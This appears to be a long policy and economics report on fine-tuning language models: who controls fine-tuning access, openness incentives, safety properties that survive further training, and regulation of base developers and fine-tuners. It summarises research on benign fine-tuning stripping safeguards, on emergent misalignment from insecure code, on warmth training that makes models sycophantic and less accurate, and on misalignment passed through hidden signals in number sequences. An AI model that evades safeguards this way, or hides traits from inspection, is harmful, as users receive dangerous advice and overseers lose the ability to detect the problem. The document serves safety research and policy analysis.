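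## Who decides whether a model can be fine-tuned

The developer of a closed model decides who can fine-tune it and can withdraw that permission, so the low cost of a training run only matters to firms that have permission. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers. By June, a company that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model couldn't start at any price.

### OpenAI's closure

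OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models with it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of products it is retiring, the service is closing in three steps:

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
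| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

Customers can keep using a model they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires its base model, which may be soon. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for supervised fine-tuning. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will leave OpenAI's API on 14 January 2027. If that is correct, and if OpenAI makes no exceptions, a customer who fine-tunes one of them on the last permitted day will be able to use the resulting model for eight days.

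OpenAI's explanation is that customers need fine-tuning less than they did. Tessl, which sells tools for AI programming, quotes an OpenAI email telling developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) gives the rest of the argument, that a prompt is now cheaper and faster for most jobs that used to need fine-tuning.

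This explanation is plausible for tone and format, but a user who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to play a character wrote in another forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, that prompts and reference material didn't produce a consistent personality. The explanation is weaker for difficult professional work, where Cursor and Harvey both improved their models by training them. Harvey used to fine-tune OpenAI models, but it built Tenet on Kimi K3.

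Customers have suggested other motives, but these are conjecture. A user in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Another user, in the discussion thread about the closure, thought that OpenAI was short of chips and might bring fine-tuning back once it had more. Both guesses fit OpenAI's own explanation, since a service that fewer customers need is a poor use of scarce chips. OpenAI may also have feared liability for customers' models, though there is no direct evidence of this. It is less likely to have wanted to lock customers in, because a company that relies on a prompt can usually switch to a rival's model more easily than one that relies on a fine-tuned model.

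### Other hosts and open weights

A model can stay available longer on another company's servers. Microsoft hosts OpenAI models on its own cloud. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by a Microsoft employee (davevoutila, 2026), promised existing customers that they could keep training both models until at least the end of September and run the fine-tuned versions until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1, Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions running for a year after training ended. Microsoft made these plans before OpenAI announced its fine-tuning closure, so they may have changed. Google Cloud offers fine-tuning of its Gemini models, but customers there also depend on the host's decisions.

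A firm that has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need continuing permission to train them. OpenAI has released open-weight models (gpt-oss), so companies can still fine-tune some OpenAI models after January, but not its leading ones.

A developer that has released the weights of one model can keep the next model's weights private. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and an API. If Meta gave Llama away partly because its models trailed the best ones, as Korinek and Vipra suggested, it had less reason to give a model away once it had one it could sell. Companies that had built on Llama kept the weights they had downloaded, but they couldn't download Muse Spark's.

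In July 2026, a group of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations published a letter defending open weights, which they said help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of what they build. Some signatories sell the computing that open models run on, so they have an interest in the outcome, but Meta's customers have just seen why lock-in and control matter.

### Retirement dates, bans and licences

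The company that hosts a model chooses when to retire it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but it may give only two weeks for preview models. It can also retire a model sooner for safety or legal reasons.

Developers also restrict what customers do with a model's answers. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid using them to train competing models. The diet-coaching firm could probably still have an OpenAI model write training conversations, because a diet coach hardly competes with ChatGPT. A company that used the answers to distil a general-purpose model would break the rule.

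Open weights usually come with a licence, and some licences limit commercial use. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama and Mistral Large as examples. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 lets companies change and sell the model, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5".

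Cursor is far above that revenue limit. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts its revenue at $608 million between 14 August and the end of September 2026, or about $380 million a month. The clause may not have bound Cursor directly, because Fireworks held the commercial licence. Still, Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, which points to a weakness of such terms. A developer can enforce a licence only against uses it knows about, whereas a company that hosts a model can refuse to run it.

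### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Xu and colleagues' model of a fine-tuner that may switch to a later rival also gives one explanation of why a developer might publish less about its model, and why it might later publish more. The established developer sets a fee w for each unit of use and a level of openness η, which covers weights, documentation, tools and rights. The fine-tuner then chooses how much work, Q, to put into adapting the model. The model assumes that users respond in proportion, so Q is also the amount of use. The fine-tuner's profit in the first period is

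(θ − w₁) · Q₁ − c · Q₁² / (1 + η₁)

where θ is its revenue per unit of use and c sets the cost of adapting. It earns the most when

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / (2c)

so a lower fee and greater openness both lead to more use.

When the rival arrives in the second period, the fine-tuner stays if kQ₁ is at least η₁, where k is the strength of model-specific learning. Substituting for Q₁ gives the most that the first developer can publish without losing its customer:

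η₁ ≤ k(θ − w₁) / (2c − k(θ − w₁))

A lower fee raises this limit, because it leads to more use and so to more learning.

Xu and colleagues name three strategies for the developer. In Harvest, the developer charges a high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer leave. In Defend, it keeps the fee high but holds openness at the limit. In Dominate, it charges a low fee to raise the limit.

In one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, θ is 5, c is 1, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and full openness is 1.5. Solving the equations for three values of k gives:

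| k | Strategy | First fee | Openness | Use in period 1 | Use in period 2 | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1, with the rival | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 9.5 |

When k is 0.15, the developer could keep its customer only by publishing very little. That would reduce current use so much that later sales wouldn't make up for it, so the developer publishes everything. At about 0.19, keeping the customer becomes more profitable, and openness drops sharply. Openness then rises slowly with k, because the customer has more to lose by switching and will tolerate a more open developer. At about 0.24, a low fee builds enough experience to be worthwhile, and openness jumps again.

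The strategy depends on the customer. A developer would gain little by trying to keep the diet-coaching firm, whose k is low. Cursor probably has a higher k, because it couldn't take its trained parameters or its engineers' knowledge of Kimi to another model.

Xu and colleagues warn that nobody can identify a developer's strategy from its fee and openness alone, because differences in quality or marketing can produce the same pattern. The model also allows only two fees and one customer. It is more useful for explaining why openness might fall and rise than for predicting when a particular developer will change course.

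### When compulsory openness backfires

In the model, a law that forced developers to publish everything would help the customers of a developer that would otherwise choose Defend, because they would get more openness at the same fee. It would have no effect on a developer that already chooses Harvest.

A law requiring full openness can lower total welfare, meaning all three firms' profits plus the value to users, if the developer would otherwise have chosen Dominate. Under Dominate, the developer charges a low fee to keep the customer. Full openness makes the rival's model so cheap to adapt that the customer will leave anyway, so the developer raises its fee. When k is 0.26 in the illustration, the law raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Use falls by 42% in the first period and rises by only 4% in the second, and total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

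The trap is small in this illustration. Within the limits of Xu and colleagues' assumptions, it appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, and welfare falls by less than 9%. For roughly the first two-thirds of the Dominate range, the law raises welfare despite the higher fee, because the second-period gain exceeds the first-period loss.

The trap can disappear if the fine-tuner can take its experience to another model. The first developer then finds the customer harder to keep and may not think a low fee is worth offering, in which case there is no low fee for a law to take away. Measures that make experience easier to carry over, such as standard formats for tests and training data, might therefore reduce the risk, though Xu and colleagues don't test any. The trap can also disappear if the published material is less useful for adapting a rival's model.

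Existing laws require much less than full openness. The EU AI Act requires developers to give technical documentation to authorities and to the firms that build on their models, but they only have to publish a summary of the training content. Documents that stay with a regulator don't make a rival's model easier to adapt, so the trap is weak evidence against such disclosure rules.

### The legal meaning of "open source"

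Governments can also encourage openness by exempting open-source models from some duties, but they disagree about which models qualify. Qiu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act does not exempt open models that their developers charge for. Singapore's guidance expects an open-source developer to provide all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model.

Qiu and colleagues study how the definition affects what developers release. They extend Laufer and colleagues' fine-tuning game by letting the generalist choose its openness ω, from nearly 0 for a closed model to 1 for a fully open one. The regulator sets a threshold, and a developer below it pays a compliance cost p. The generalist's profit is

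(εω + δ(1 − ω)) · α₁ − α₀ω − c · α₁(1 − ω) − p

Here α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning and α₁ is its performance afterwards. δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, and ε is the benefit to the generalist's reputation from an open one. Opening the model costs α₀ω, and c is now the cost of hosting. The last term drops out if ω reaches the threshold.

The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply but has to host more of it. Its best choice is

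α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

Suppose α₀, δ and ε are all 0.5, c is 0.1 and p is 0.18. The generalist's profit is then 0.02 if it keeps the model almost closed, 0.03 if it opens the model to 0.6, and −0.03 if it opens it fully. If a model opened to 0.6 legally qualifies as open source, the generalist opens it to 0.6. If the law requires full openness (1), the generalist keeps the model almost closed and pays the compliance cost. If that cost were above 0.20, the generalist would lose money whether or not it opened the model, so it wouldn't release it.

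A strict definition can therefore produce less openness than a lenient one. The effect depends on the model's starting performance. Qiu and colleagues find that starting performance also determines whether moving the threshold or raising the penalty changes a developer's decision more. Without regulation, developers in the game tend to close their models as starting performance rises, because a strong model earns enough without a specialist's help.

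This matches the general pattern Qiu and colleagues found in real releases, where the best closed models were ahead of the best open-weight ones in each generation. But the game assumes that an open model earns its developer only reputation, which leaves out an important motive. Companies such as Alibaba and Nvidia publish models to help sell something else, so they may meet a strict definition that would put off a developer with nothing else to sell.

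### SpaceX buys Cursor

A fine-tuner can make its access more secure by merging with a base developer. Economists call this vertical integration, because the two companies work at different stages of making the same product. Xu and colleagues model a merged firm that charges itself no fee, is fully open with its own product team and uses only its own base model.

In the illustration with k at 0.15, the merger raises use in the first period from 3.1 to 6.3 because the fee disappears. Use in the second period falls from 14.1 to 12.1 because the merged firm has given up a rival model that would have been cheaper to adapt. The two firms' joint profit rises by about 6% while users lose about a tenth of their benefit, so the firms may want a merger that is bad for their users. When k is 0.20 or 0.26, the fine-tuner would have stayed with the same developer even without the merger, and users gain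 from it.

SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its Grok models in February 2026. In April, it announced that it could either buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to work with it (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*, 2026). It completed the purchase on 14 August (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026).

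Cursor also sold access to other developers' models, including OpenAI's. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them by using OpenAI's models to train its own.

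The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline and then, on 2 December, announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor's product Grok Build. Constantin reports that the product now offers the whole GPT-6 family and the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models' outputs. Grok Build's command-line version also supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

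The merged company has therefore kept access to its rivals' models. Xu and colleagues find that keeping this access is better for users than complete integration, because the firm can use a rival's model wherever that is more profitable. However, if the firm gains enough experience with its own model, it may prefer that model for everything, even where a rival's would be better for users. SpaceX has another reason to favour Grok, because it pays no outside developer when a customer uses Grok.

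The theory only partly fits the deal. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi, so it didn't merge with the developer whose model it knew best, and some of its experience may not transfer to Grok. Cursor also gave a different reason for the deal than the theory does. In *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026), it points to SpaceX's huge supply of chips, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Xu and colleagues' model doesn't include a shortage of computing.

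The model also doesn't allow for a supplier that refuses to deal with a merged firm. Cursor nearly lost access to OpenAI's models because of who had bought it, regardless of its product's quality or price. It can't lose downloaded Kimi weights that way. If Cursor phases out Chinese open-weight models, as it has told Congress it may, it will depend more on SpaceX's models and on contracts with its competitors.

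## Which safety properties survive fine-tuning

Moonshot can't recall the Kimi weights that Cursor and other firms have downloaded, so any safety properties it wants those copies to have must be in the weights at release and must survive further training by others. Some safety properties survive much better than others, which matters for responsibility because it makes little sense to blame a firm for a failure it couldn't prevent.

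### Knowledge, behaviour and outside protections

A model may be safe on some topic because it knows too little to be dangerous, or because its developer has trained it to behave safely despite what it knows, for example to refuse certain requests or send people to a doctor. A company can also add protections outside the model by filtering questions and answers, watching for suspicious use and suspending customers.

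Fine-tuning a model doesn't change a filter that runs separately from it, but the filter helps only if the company running the model keeps it switched on. With open weights, the base developer can recommend a filter but can't make anyone use it.

Trained behaviour is more fragile than missing knowledge. Suppose a model would answer a dangerous question half the time, and safety training cuts the odds by a factor of 1,000. It then answers about once in 1,000 tries. If later fine-tuning raises those odds a hundredfold, it answers about 9% of the time. But if the model never learned the subject and would hit on the right answer once in a billion tries, the same hundredfold increase raises that only to once in ten million.

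O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared the two kinds of safety in models with 6.9 billion parameters. After pretraining one model, they added a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. They pretrained others on text with material related to biological weapons removed. Then they trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models knew no more about the missing topics than before, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so someone fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose could remove a safeguard without noticing.

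People can also deliberately weaken safeguards by fine-tuning a model. Williams and colleagues point out that a firm can raise the risk even through a legitimate improvement, because a more capable model may also be more capable of harm.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, a side effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

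Later work suggests that emergent misalignment is real but far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two. The problem was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with over 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be worse affected (a correlation of 0.67). Small firms can still face this risk, because hosts will fine-tune a trillion-parameter model for about $100.

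The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Some hosts don't let customers inspect a model partway through training. Those customers could instead use a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

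Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found less benefit from changing the training schedule. On one narrow task, they found no strong run that stayed better aligned while fitting the training examples equally well. The two results are compatible if early stopping works mainly by training the model less. A firm would then have to give up a little performance for safety, which may be worthwhile.

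Zhang and colleagues also found that the damage varied between questions. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A base developer might therefore be able to identify the questions where its model is most vulnerable before anyone customises it, though a practical test is still some way off.

Emergent misalignment is probably not the main danger for the diet coach, because none of its 5,000 conversations recommends anything harmful. A software company that trains a model on its own old code is closer to Betley and colleagues' experiment, although most real code has fewer flaws than their examples.

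### Training a model to be warm

The diet-coaching firm should worry more about an experiment with harmless training data. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between people and language models, containing 3,667 pairs of messages, and rewrote each of the model's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the result. Four were open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, trained with adapters. The fifth was GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's hosted service.

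They tested each model before and after this training on questions with checkable answers, using 500 questions from each of three tests and 125 from a fourth. The warm models made more mistakes on all four:

| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

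After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.43 points. The abstracts of this preprint and of the *Nature* version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), both give a range of 10 to 30 points. The higher figures presumably come from particular models and kinds of message, so the averages are a safer guide to what a typical firm would see.

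The warm models' error rates exceeded the originals' by more when messages had personal content. The gap grew from 6.8 points to 11.9 when users said they were sad. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect by training two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so warmth seems to be the cause. A written instruction to be warm, without fine-tuning, also made the models less accurate, although the effect was smaller and less consistent. The firm therefore can't avoid the problem just by using a written instruction instead of fine-tuning.

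Most standard tests didn't detect the warm models' loss of accuracy. The models did about as well as the originals on school maths and, with one exception, on a broad test of knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Fine-tuning in this experiment reduced accuracy but preserved refusals, whereas ordinary training undid a safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Their runs used far more text and a different kind of safeguard, which may explain the difference. A firm can't assume that either result applies to its own model.

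### Testing the diet coach

The diet coach closely resembles the warm models. The firm used a similar number of examples, and its users often write about their health while feeling bad about themselves. A user who plans a long fast may also wrongly believe that it is safe. This combination led to the largest errors in the warm models.

The coach could turn out worse than the models in the study. Ibrahim and colleagues changed only the tone of each reply, but the firm picked conversations in which human coaches were encouraging. Those coaches may have praised most of their clients' plans, and the model could have learned to praise plans in general. But the study used short questions with definite answers, and nobody has shown that its figures apply to advice about fasting.

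The firm could easily have compared the two models on fifty fasting questions, but that might have been too few. Suppose the original model gets 10% of them wrong and the warm one 18.6%. That is about five mistakes against nine, which could easily be chance. On 1,000 questions it would be 100 against 186, which is very unlikely to be chance. The questions should also sound like real users, including their shame, hope and mistaken beliefs, because neutral questions from a medical exam would understate the problem.

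The base developer couldn't have run this test for the diet coach, but it could have fine-tuned its own model to be warm and published how much accuracy the model lost. The training would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Every firm that wanted a friendly assistant could then have known to check for a similar loss.

### Leaving material out of pretraining

Keeping a model from learning something is the most durable safeguard a base developer has. O'Brien and colleagues flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". For most of pretraining they removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final stage, one version of the filter used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

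The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on text about the topics removed from their pretraining data. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated subjects. The diet coach's training run used only 15 million tokens, none of them about dangerous biology, so light customisation of this kind is very unlikely to restore the filtered knowledge. Composer 2's training was far larger than anything O'Brien and colleagues tested.

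Filtering adds little to the cost of training a model. The classifier stage used an estimated 0.83% as much compute as the training itself. The same share of Kimi K2's pretraining cost, roughly estimated at $7.5 million, would be about $62,000. The true share would probably be lower for a large model, because the classifier's cost depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained.

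Filtering pretraining data also removes harmless text. A blocklist that includes "pathogen" will remove a good deal of ordinary medical writing, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that losing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't show. The developer also has to choose which topics to filter before pretraining. If it discovers a new danger later, it can't use filtering to remove that knowledge from a finished model.

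A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the relevant passage came with the question. They note that a person who can look up the information may gain little from the model. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of their defences withstood every kind of attack. Their models were small and weak by current standards, and the tests covered only knowledge, which is just part of what someone would need to cause harm.

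"Deep Ignorance" argues that 300 million tokens of training data is not a large amount for a determined attacker, and that good training material is likely to be harder to get. The documents and questions used in the paper had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models that had seen fewer examples of toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. One proposed explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. The diet coach has the same problem, because a model trained without any documents about fasting wouldn't know that long fasts are dangerous.

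### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried a version of this on a leading open-weight model. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

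Moonshot then tested the model in-house on finding and exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%, so the removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement.

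One likely reason is that Moonshot started late. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Another is that hacking overlaps heavily with programming. A model that understands how software works can work out a lot about how to break it. Moonshot wanted to keep that understanding and largely succeeded. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

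Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how well the reduction would survive fine-tuning. Deep Ignorance is weak evidence here, because its models were trained on almost none of the dangerous material. A firm that trained K3.1 Pro heavily on code, for ordinary reasons, might well restore some of the lost skill.

Moonshot's modest aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports. That standard depends on how K3.1 Pro compares with models people can already use. In Moonshot's tests, it came behind the best closed models and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7%. One developer's restraint does limited good while a stronger alternative is available, and also makes that developer's model less useful to companies that want to find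 flaws in their own software.

The weights were on Hugging Face by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If Moonshot now decides that 81% is too high, it can lower it only in the next model.

### Checks in hosted fine-tuning

A host can screen the training examples, adjust the training, test the finished model and watch how people use it.

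Screening the training data is the obvious first step and should catch openly dangerous examples. It would not have caught the problem with the diet coach, because nothing is wrong with any single conversation. OpenAI's service accepted the warm conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-4o, and there was little reason to reject them. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) warns that emergent misalignment can also be hard to spot from the training data alone.

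In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on flawed code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, though nobody would find the problem by reading the numbers. For firms that save money by having another model write their training examples, the source of the data may therefore be as important as its content.

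The host can also change the training itself. Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways to do this, including a penalty for moving too far from a safe version of the model. They tested whether each method prevented broad misalignment, let the model learn what the customer wanted, and kept its answers coherent. Mixing general-purpose examples into the customer's data worked best overall, provided the host chose examples to which an aligned model and a misaligned one assign very different probabilities. The host pays for the extra training and must first make a misaligned model to choose the examples.

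Testing the finished model catches some problems that screening misses, and automated testing is cheap. Generating a thousand 300-token answers would cost about $4.50 at Fireworks' standard price for Kimi K3, plus the cost of having another model mark them. Having a dietitian read them would cost thousands of dollars, which no host will spend on a $150 job. Hosts will therefore rely on automatic marking and general questions, but the warmth study suggests that general questions can miss the errors that matter to a particular firm's users.

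False alarms are another problem. If a host tests 100,000 customised models and wrongly flags 1% of them, 1,000 customers face a delay or a refusal. A host that wants to avoid this will set a more lenient threshold and miss more real failures.

Once the coach is in use, the host can see conversations that testing didn't cover. It can add a filter for every customer at once, or suspend a single model. But it sees only the messages, so advice on getting through the third day of a fast may look harmless because the host doesn't know the user's weight or medical history. Customers with confidential data may also not want anyone reading their conversations.

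A firm that runs its own open-weight model can build similar protections. The diet-coaching firm could have a second, unmodified model check each exchange and hold back anything about long fasts, laxatives or fainting. The firm never trained this second model to be warm, so it wouldn't have the behaviours the coach acquired from that training. Checking 10,000 messages a month would cost about $3 at the average price of open models. If the second model wrongly stopped 1% of messages, someone would have to review 100 a month.

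### Who controls what

Control depends on information as well as access. Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuners may know too little about the base model to find the risks they create, while base developers can't predict every change that others will make. The diet-coaching firm needed its base developer's knowledge of the model, and the developer needed to know how the firm was changing it.

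The table shows who could realistically act, whether or not the law requires it or the firm has a reason to pay for it. In hosted fine-tuning, the host is often also the base model's developer.

| Failure | Access | Who can foresee it | Who can prevent it | Who can detect it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model has dangerous knowledge | Open weights | Base developer | Base developer, by filtering training data | Base developer before release; anyone who tests the model afterwards | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
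| The base model has dangerous knowledge | Hosted | Base developer | Base developer, by filtering training data; host, by blocking answers | Base developer and host | Host, by adding filters or withdrawing the model |
| Fine-tuning accidentally makes the model less accurate or careful | Open weights | Fine-tuner, for its own users; base developer, in general terms | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |
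| Fine-tuning accidentally makes the model less accurate or careful | Hosted | Fine-tuner, for its own users; host, in general terms | Fine-tuner and host | Fine-tuner and host | Fine-tuner, by retraining; host, by suspending the model |
| Someone weakens the safeguards on purpose | Open weights | Base developer, in general terms | Base developer, only for knowledge it left out | A cloud company that rents out the machines, occasionally | Nobody, for copies already in circulation |
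| Someone weakens the safeguards on purpose | Hosted | Host | Host, in part | Host, in part | Host |
| The finished product gives a user dangerous advice | Open weights | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner, with its own filter | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |
| The finished product gives a user dangerous advice | Hosted | Fine-tuner; host, less well | Fine-tuner and host | Fine-tuner and host | Fine-tuner and host |

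## Safety rules for base developers, fine-tuners or both

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety rule for fine-tuners alone can make the finished product less safe than it would have been without any rule, because a base developer that can count on fine-tuners to meet the standard may do less itself. A regulator might consider such a rule because a fine-tuner like the diet-coaching firm is the last to change the model before the public uses it and knows the most about its users.

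### A game with safety floors

The paper adds safety rules to the three researchers' earlier game about sharing revenue. In the simplest version, a product's safety is a single number, and customers pay more for a safer product. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the base model, the finished product, both or neither.
2. The base developer builds a model with safety b₀, which costs it c₀b₀².
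3. The fine-tuner raises the safety to b₁, which costs it c₁(b₁ − b₀)². It can also drop the project, and then neither firm earns anything.
4. The product brings in revenue of r·b₁. The developer gets a share δ and the fine-tuner gets the rest.

Their profits are

Developer: δ · r · b₁ − c₀ · b₀²

Fine-tuner: (1 − δ) · r · b₁ − c₁ · (b₁ − b₀)²

If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue evenly, each firm earns half a unit for every unit of safety in the finished product. Each firm adds safety until any more would cost more than it brings in. Without a rule, the developer builds a model with safety 0.25 and the fine-tuner raises it to 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

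### Why a weak rule backfires

If the regulator requires finished products to reach 0.49 and makes only the fine-tuner responsible, safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded the requirement. The fine-tuner has to reach 0.49 whatever level of safety the developer provides, so the developer can stop investing in safety altogether. The developer still receives half the revenue, and its profit rises to 0.245. The fine-tuner also receives 0.245 but spends 0.2401 on safety, which leaves it about 0.005, just enough to make the project worthwhile.

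Between 0.375 and 0.50, a lower floor reduces safety more. The developer saves 0.0625 by doing nothing and loses half a unit of revenue for each unit of lost safety, so it will accept a fall in safety of up to 0.125. A floor just above 0.375 therefore makes the product almost 25% less safe. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by cutting back than it would save. A floor above 0.50 makes the product safer.

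In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but asks nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know every restaurant has to inspect the food.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor will backfire however the firms split the revenue, as long as both get a share. Safety falls less if the developer's share is smaller. With a 20% share, for example, it falls by at most 10%. Renegotiating the split after the regulator announces the floor doesn't necessarily help. If the firms choose the split that maximises their total profit under the 0.49 floor, the developer gets about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, but the product's safety still ends up at 0.49.

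In a fuller version of the game, the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues find that weak safety floors still backfire as long as both firms would have invested in both without a rule. If customers didn't pay for safety at all, there would be no safety investment for a weak floor to discourage.

### Floors for both firms

The table compares several rules in the even-split example. The rows for a floor of 1 on the fine-tuner alone and a floor on the developer alone come from applying the paper's formulas.

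| Rule | Base model's safety | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and fine-tuner 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

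Setting minimum safety levels for both firms doubles the product's safety and raises each firm's profit by a third. Without them, each firm invests too little because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, although their total profit would be highest if each added 0.5.

The two firms can't rely on promises to do so. Once the developer has built a model with safety 0.5, the fine-tuner would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise and 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it earns without an agreement. It expects this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount. A legal floor solves the problem because it binds the fine-tuner. A contract that set safety targets might do the same if each firm could check the other's work.

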